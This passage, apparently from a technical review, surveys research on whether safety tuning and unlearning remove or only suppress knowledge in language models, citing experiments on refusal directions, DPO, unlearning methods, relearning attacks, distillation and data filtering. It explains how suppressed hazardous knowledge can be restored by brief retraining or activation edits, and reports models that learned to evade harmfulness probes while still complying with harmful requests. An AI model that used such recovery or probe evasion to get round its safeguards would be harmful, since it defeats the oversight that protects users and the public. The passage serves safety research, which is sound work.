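The *refusal direction*, which they calculated in the same way from harmful and harmless requests, was very different in the base model and the tuned ones. To test whether it had the same effect, they added each direction to the models' states and counted how often the models then refused harmless requests:

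| Direction added | Llama after SFT | Fully tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 85% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | 100% | 98% |
| From the fully tuned model | not tested | 100% |

The base model's direction still worked on most requests after SFT but hardly at all on the fully tuned model. This fits the rise in refusals of harmful requests, from 21% in the base model to 98% in the fully tuned one. Tuning had to build most of the refusal behaviour, whereas the base model had already learned which cities are in France.

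The study tested simple facts, not hazardous knowledge. But nothing in the training objectives would make a model store a dangerous fact differently from a harmless one.

### Toxic language after DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what DPO does inside a model, using GPT-2 medium. In the fully connected part of each layer, every neuron adds a fixed vector to the representation, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

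Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors were practically unchanged. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic neurons had become less active because small changes elsewhere had shifted the representations that reached them. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it.

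Later work supports the conclusion but only part of the proposed mechanism. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO and set the activations of each model's 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO values. This lowered toxicity less than DPO did, so lower activation of these neurons doesn't explain the whole effect.

| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed | After DPO |
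|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the representation away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards it, so the net effect was less toxic text. The four groups in the table contain the neurons that moved it away, and changing them together had about as large an effect as DPO.

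Toxic neurons explained a larger share of the effect in GPT-2 medium than in the other three models, so the original choice of model made that explanation look stronger than it would have in the others. In all four models, the neurons' own vectors barely changed. Tiny changes to many weights can greatly alter behaviour, so similar weights alone don't prove that a model has kept an ability.

### A thin layer over old abilities

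Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested for old abilities directly, in networks small enough to examine closely (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*). One network learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get every answer right by counting a and adding one.

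The network largely kept its old calculation. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the internal states, although the network no longer reported it. When the learning rate was low, the researchers traced the new behaviour to as few as 5 to 15 neurons. They call such a change a *wrapper* because it leaves the old calculation in place and changes only what happens to its result.

Researchers found something similar in small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in three different ways to stop writing plot twists, then used probes to look for information about twists in the middle layers. None of the three methods removed a meaningful amount of this information at the lower learning rate, and although more was removed at the higher rate, much remained.

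Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six newer base models with their tuned versions and also found that tuning mostly changes the readout. In one task, the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers didn't, and tuning made the answers worse on average. In the other task, the models judged whether statements with and without "not" were true. Probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models still answered badly, and tuning fixed their answers.

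A tuned model may therefore use its information better or worse than the base model did, and even a small set of examples can determine which. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the tuning data, the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgements of chat messages became worse than chance. Probe results on the texts themselves hardly changed.

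Tuning that is "thin" can still affect early and middle layers. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another, and found that the important weight changes were in early layers for the first task and middle layers for the second. For true and false statements, the representation of the statement also contributed to the improvement, strongly in one of the four models tested.

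### Equally safe answers, different internal states

If tuning mostly changes the readout, two models could refuse equally well and still differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. One model in each pair had only safety training. The other was first trained on 1,000 harmful answers and then given the same safety training. Both gave almost no harmful answers on a standard test.

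While the models gave their safe answers, the researchers translated each internal state into its 20 highest-ranked words. A second AI system, which didn't know which model the words came from, judged whether each word named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. At all three sizes, models with the harmful history had more such words on average. The largest average difference was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference reached 0.255 words per list near the middle layer.

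The difference is small, but it shows that refusal scores don't always reflect a model's history. It doesn't show that the model has dangerous knowledge, since the word "phishing" can appear in a model's internal states because the model has recognised a request for phishing. The study tried to separate recognition from harmful intent, but its human check covered only whether the words were relevant, not which of the two they reflected.

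Instructions in a prompt have a similar effect without changing any weights. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that probes could detect a concept more easily when the prompt told the model to avoid mentioning it than when the prompt didn't bring it up, so a model told to avoid a subject evidently still represents it. This was true even when the instruction described the concept without naming it.

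Some researchers have tried to change the internal states directly by making a probe's output part of the training objective. This has the same problem as adversarial training against a single decoder. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models learned to satisfy fixed harmfulness probes perfectly while their harmful compliance stayed high, because their activations had moved to where the probes no longer recognised them. Retraining the probes throughout reduced harmful answers. However, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that new probes could still detect toxicity accurately after this kind of tuning, but could not determine whether the model had lost its toxic reasoning or only stopped expressing it.

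### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

SFT and reinforcement learning can teach the same task but damage other abilities to different degrees. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks stayed nearly the same when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

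To find out what predicts this forgetting, the researchers took a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained.

| What changed during further training | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
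|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the original network's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the trained network's outputs | 0.93 |
| Activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, the first measurement explained 71%. The distance the weights move is a poor guide by comparison. Other researchers reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of the weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. The training behind those reports used a number format with only two or three significant digits, so very small updates disappeared. With a more precise format, the models performed just as well, and the updates were no longer limited to a small fraction of the weights.

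Reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, right answer B 30% of the time and right answer C 10% of the time. If both right answers earn the same reward, Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies that reinforcement learning ends, under ideal conditions, with 75% B and 25% C, the same ratio as before. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.92 nats. If an SFT dataset contains only C, the model has to move all its probability to C, and the divergence is 2.30 nats.

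How much a network forgets depends more on which answers it is trained on than on whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. In the small network, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the original outputs.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most of its tests. The main protection came from continuing to train the model on its own fresh answers. SFT on correct answers written by the starting model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, while SFT on answers collected anew at the start of each pass caused much less.

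The result for the starting model's own answers is a little surprising, because in theory the correct ones are the closest possible target. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed, limited set of answers also teaches the model their wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that something like this can happen in a simple linear model. There, SFT disturbed earlier predictions even when every example was correct, because the model also had to fit the examples' style.

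### When tuning does alter knowledge

These results are the best evidence that tuning alters a model's existing knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found serious forgetting even with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Combining a KL penalty with data that resembled the earlier training data nearly eliminated the forgetting. The penalty made little difference in Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments. It probably helped here because supervised fine-tuning lacks the protection against forgetting that comes from training on the model's own answers.

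Du and colleagues also found that tuning adds representations that the base model can't use. The tuned model could almost always use internal states copied from the base model, but copying in the opposite direction often failed.

Tuning can change a model's scores only by a limited amount on requests it barely affects. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores run from 0 to 1, the change in a model's average score on any set of prompts is at most the average of √(2 KL) on those prompts. A KL divergence of 0.005 on every prompt therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points. The divergence is large by design on harmful requests, so the theorem allows a large loss of knowledge there but doesn't imply one.

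Lower benchmark scores don't prove that a model has lost knowledge, because benchmarks measure only its answers. The weaker probe results that Jain and colleagues found at higher learning rates are better evidence of internal damage. But this kind of forgetting mostly affects whatever the new training fails to protect, such as mathematics or general knowledge. It isn't specific to dangerous facts, and developers try to prevent it because it makes models less useful.

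### Harmful knowledge in published models

Whether safety tuning removes harmful knowledge or only hides it matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests and replace the model. Once the weights are public, other people can run and modify their own copies, which the company can't take back.

Behaviour that safety tuning has suppressed can return, sometimes without anyone intending it. A low rate of harmful answers at release is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave later, and even weaker evidence about what it knows. A developer deciding whether to release a model should assume that most of the base model's knowledge remains, unless tests of the knowledge itself show otherwise.

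Safety tuning is still useful because most people use models as released. In the example with β = 1, it makes a harmful answer thousands of times less likely for them. But for knowledge that would be dangerous if anyone had it, developers need an objective that targets the knowledge itself, as unlearning tries to do, or training data that never contained it.

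## Unlearning: removing knowledge or suppressing its output

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. The usual objectives score only the model's outputs, or its activations at a few layers, on a sample of texts. In most tests, a little retraining brings back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Training a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs, or keeping the knowledge out of the original training, works much better but takes more compute.

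### A model that never saw the data

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, state the usual standard of success formally. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, D_f the *forget set* that someone wants removed, and D_r the *retain set*, which is everything else. An unlearning method U succeeds if

U(A(D), D_f) ≈ A(D_r)

so the unlearned model should be statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so most studies just check that the unlearned model does badly on the forget set and well on other material.

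*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal more directly. Suppose Y is the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and θ is the trained weights. An unlearning method U removes the fact only if the mutual information I(U(θ);Y) is 0. The weights after unlearning would then be the same if the organisation had started a year later, apart from the randomness of training.

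A model can meet the first standard but fail the second, because a model that never saw one document may have learned the same fact from another. The second standard is the relevant one for dangerous knowledge.

Retraining a model without the data to be forgotten doesn't give unlearning a single fixed target. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained small language models on invented facts, then trained reference models on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. Repeating this retraining typically changed the loss on a fact, by up to 0.93 nats for nine facts in ten. Unlearned models could also match the reference on the phrasings used in training and still retain the facts. On new phrasings, these models' loss was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned the facts.

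*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves with a small example that matching a retrained model can even require learning something new. One feature predicts the answer throughout the data. A second feature points to the right answer in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set, at strengths that make the two effects cancel, so a network trained on everything ignores it. Removing the forget set, however small, makes the second feature predictive, and a retrained network relies on it almost entirely. Training the original network on random labels for the forget set never makes it rely on the second feature, and raising its loss on the forget set can take nearly as long as retraining to do so. But a developer who only wants to remove a recipe for a poison doesn't need the rest of the model to match a retrained one.

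### What the objectives reward

Most unlearning methods minimise a loss of the form

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where L_retain protects other abilities and λ sets its weight. They differ mainly in the first term.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set. The loss it minimizes, L_forget, is therefore the average of ln π(y|x), the log probability of the text to be forgotten. The gradient is largest for the weights that affect this probability most. A small change near the output that makes the text improbable lowers L_forget just as removing the fact would. L_forget also has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it long after the model does worse on the text than a model that never saw it. This often damages the model's performance on everything else.

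*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) avoids some of this damage. It keeps only the part of DPO that concerns the rejected answer:

L_forget = (2/β) × average of ln[1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β]

where π₀ is the model before unlearning. If r is the ratio π/π₀, the gradient is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent. This factor is 1 at the start. At β = 1, it has fallen to 0.02 by the time the text is 100 times less probable. The same weights move as before, but training loses interest in a text once the model no longer produces it, whatever remains inside.

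*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) scrambles activations instead. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as pushing the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction when the model reads forget-set text, and keeping them close to their original values on other text. The gradient reaches only the weights up to those layers. If every forget-set text produced the same activations there, those activations would have lost information. But a model can also get close to the target by recognising the subject and adding a large random vector, which leaves the stored facts in place.

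None of these losses would be higher if the facts stayed in the weights in a form that the output didn't use. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the output can reveal far less than the model's last representation contains. A language model turns that representation into one score per token, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Changing the representation along a direction that adds the same amount to every score therefore doesn't change the output. If the readout's sensitivity to a direction is at most ε, then under the paper's assumptions the output reveals at most ε² times the variance of the sensitive signal along that direction. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.01, this limit is 0.0001 nats. The amount of information in the representation doesn't depend on ε.

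Dolgova and colleagues also prove that hidden information can return to the output after a single training step. Suppose one model's last representation contains only shape, with a readout weight of 1, while a second model's contains shape and colour, with readout weights (1, 0). Squares have shape value 1, and colour is 1 for red and −1 for blue, so both models output 1 for every square. A training step that raises the score of a red square changes each readout in proportion to that square's representation. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.1 and (1.1, 0.1). The first model then outputs 1.1 for both red and blue squares, while the second outputs 1.2 for red and 1.0 for blue.

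### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Researchers test unlearning by retraining the model, but a model retrained on the forgotten facts may simply learn them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. They divide the facts into five groups of 157, retrain the unlearned model on four groups, and test it on the fifth. If the facts are gone, retraining shouldn't improve the model's answers on the fifth group, but if the model has only learned to suppress them, retraining may undo the suppression for all five groups.

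They tested Llama 3 8B after unlearning with each of three methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of historical events and the answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The *recovery rate* was the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%.

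The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, complete removal would still give a recovery rate of 31%, and a rate of 88% would mean that retraining recovered about 82% of the accuracy above chance. Harsher unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other questions to 25%, the model still did well on the forgotten years after retraining.

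The results differed for facts that the researchers had added themselves by fine-tuning the model on randomly generated birthdays. When they unlearned these birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of this knowledge. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge. TOFU, a popular benchmark of invented authors, uses such facts.

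A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, because a model could hide each fact in a different way. To check the test, the researchers built a model in which the knowledge certainly survived. They taught it birthdays with 98% accuracy by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect at least this kind of hiding.

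### Reversible and irreversible damage

Xu and colleagues mostly retrained the unlearned models on the forget set itself, which makes it harder to tell recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. They applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, at several learning rates. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The arrows show the change from before to after retraining.

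| Unlearning method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate rate | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Random labels, moderate rate | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.4% → 65.3% |
| NPO, moderate rate | 51.0% → 82.7% | 52.3% → 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, rate six times higher | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Random labels, rate six times higher | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| NPO, rate six times higher | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |

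The forget-set scores in the first three rows end up above the original 78.9%, so some of the gain is probably new learning. The retain-set scores are better evidence that knowledge survived, because they rose from almost nothing to their old level even though retraining used none of that material. The model looked completely ruined but had kept most of what it needed. At the higher rate, gradient ascent and random labels did permanent damage, but it affected everything, not just the forget set.

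Developers want a model to permanently lose the forget set and nothing else. Xu and colleagues came closest with a method that updates only influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after retraining on unrelated text. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 percentage points, and they did not retrain the model on any of the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

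### Masking neurons and late layers

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression inside the network. They estimated a neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The result is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. If unlearning erased a fact, positive influences should shrink. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with three billion weights, most methods instead strengthened negative influences more than they weakened positive ones. Much of the unlearning therefore came from neurons that had learned to suppress the answer.

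They then added a penalty that discourages negative influences from growing. To test it, they retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten facts, which were about celebrities, and measured accuracy on the rest. They also retrained models on ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts. Before retraining, every model scored 0% on the questions tested.

| Unlearning method | After retraining on a tenth of the facts | After retraining on ordinary instructions |
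|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss and the new penalty | 14.8% | 13.3% |

The penalty made a large difference to the method it was added to. But random guessing gets about a third of these questions right, so only the three highest scores in the first column are clear evidence that knowledge returned. The scores in the second column are weak evidence for any conclusion.

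Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of unlearned models still contain the forgotten answers. For each layer, they trained a decoder to write out those answers, using 80% of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. When asked for a year mentioned in a news story, one model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder on its 28th layer gave the correct year, 2005. Across invented biographies, news and hazardous biology, the decoders usually recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. RMU had looked effective in earlier work with linear probes, but these decoders recovered a lot from models unlearned with it.

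They also propose an objective that does reward removal, at least from the activations. They train decoders at several layers and change the model so that even the best decoders fail. As with other adversarial training, new decoders might still succeed, so the retraining results matter more. For news articles, the original model scored 56.3 on reproducing the text. NPO cut this to 0.3, but retraining on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5. With the new objective, the score was 0.9 before retraining and 26.8 after, which is better than NPO but still far from removal. On the invented biographies, the two methods had the same score after retraining.

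Suppression may happen mainly in a network's late layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught two open models the TOFU facts in one of five languages, then used DPO to make them answer "I don't know" about two of the dataset's 200 authors. They compared the models' internal states for each question before and after unlearning, and found that the states pointed in nearly the same direction through the early and middle layers but separated in the late ones.

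How complete the forgetting looked depended heavily on the language used for unlearning. Before unlearning, a Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors it was meant to forget. Unlearning the facts in English lowered this score by 90 points, compared with only 17 when the same facts were unlearned in German.

The researchers then measured how unlearning a different group of authors shifted the activations, and subtracted that shift from the unlearned model's states. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The shift came from other authors, so it can't have supplied the missing facts. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the correction using the forget set itself. A second analysis casts some doubt on the idea that unlearning leaves early layers untouched.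 For Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10.

### Putting the original features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers without any retraining. Their networks started from weights pretrained on a large photo collection, learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and then had to forget birds. A *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time, identified the features most specific to birds. The researchers replaced these features in the unlearned network with

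ĥ = h_unl + 10(h_orig − h_unl)

where h_unl is the feature's value in the unlearned network and h_orig its value in the original network for the same picture. If the later layers then recognised birds again, they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the information and not deleted it.

| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | Features restored at layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
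| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn (changes selected weights) | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Retraining from the pretrained weights, without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test itself supplies the information about birds. It runs the picture through the original network and inserts the resulting features into the unlearned network at up to ten times their normal strength. If a feature's original value is 2 and the unlearned network has lost it completely, the inserted value can reach 20. A high score therefore shows that the later layers can still turn such features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned network could have produced them.

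The network in the third row never saw CIFAR-10's birds, so it is close to the usual standard of successful unlearning, yet it "recovered" almost completely. Jang and colleagues attribute this to bird features learned in pretraining. Such features probably exist, but the test would insert them whether or not the network already had them. Very strong features could also favour "bird" partly by lowering the scores of the other nine classes, which are the only ones this network learned to recognise in its later training.

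The 0% for EU-K is ambiguous for the same reason. This method resets a network's last layers to random weights and retrains them without the forgotten class. The new layers have never learned to use the original network's features, so they could fail the test even if the earlier layers still represented birds perfectly. Training a probe on the unlearned network's own activations would be a better test of whether it still represents birds.

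### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues ran probably the cleanest test of whether changing a model's outputs is enough to remove knowledge. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. By the usual standard this is close to perfect unlearning, but when both models were then trained on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle did.

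They also used *distillation*, which trains one network to copy another's outputs, to teach the same outputs to a third network that started from random weights. This network then learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The bilingual model had been trained with the same loss, but from different starting weights. That loss does little to remove Korean knowledge that no longer affects the bilingual model's outputs, and it doesn't train a fresh network to acquire any.

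In practice there is no oracle to copy, so the researchers suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method and distilled the resulting model into a fresh network. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, sometimes almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor. In an arithmetic experiment, where models had to forget multiplication and division, RMU left only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, against 80% for a method that makes outputs as uncertain as possible. The student of the RMU model was also less robust.

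Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as training one. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. Distillation from the undamaged copy then restores the wanted abilities. More damage gives more robust forgetting and needs more repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

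The method worked less well on a larger pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B. In tests with the WMDP questions, it slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge benchmark by 4.88% on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think the scores fell because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to meet the standard is to leave the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, they used a more selective version that rechecked flagged documents with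 a small classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on the hazardous-biology questions and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering affects only what a model stores in its weights. The filtered models could still use relevant information supplied in the prompt. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

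Filtering also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. A looser filter would let more dangerous text through, and larger models may need fewer examples to learn from it.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues try to make labelling mistakes less costly by training on everything and controlling where the knowledge goes. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, and treat three kinds of text differently:

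- Text that clearly concerns the subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that clearly doesn't concern it passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Uncertain text updates everything.

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. Unlabelled text about the subject also mostly updated these weights, presumably because they already contributed heavily to predicting such text, which made the gradient largest there. In small models trained on stories in English and Spanish, whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, Spanish was therefore harder to recover from the output than it was with filtering. The leak into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

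In a larger experiment, they trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
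| Removable weights | 92 million tokens |

Removable weights worked as well as the strict filter and left the model better at neighbouring subjects, because it had learned from articles about them. Training needed about 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general text. These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend with size covers a narrow range, so it is too early to assume that the method works as well in large models.

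Developers must plan for this before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move knowledge after training, in models whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Hazardous text updates only the routers and a designated group of experts. General text can't use that group and updates the other experts instead. According to the paper, the old copy of the hazardous knowledge in the other experts should decay because training no longer reinforces it. A developer could then remove the designated group.

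That expectation needs testing. The old copy gets no gradient from hazardous text, so it can fade only if it interferes with performance on general text or if weight decay shrinks it. The method also freezes the attention weights and the experts that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain.
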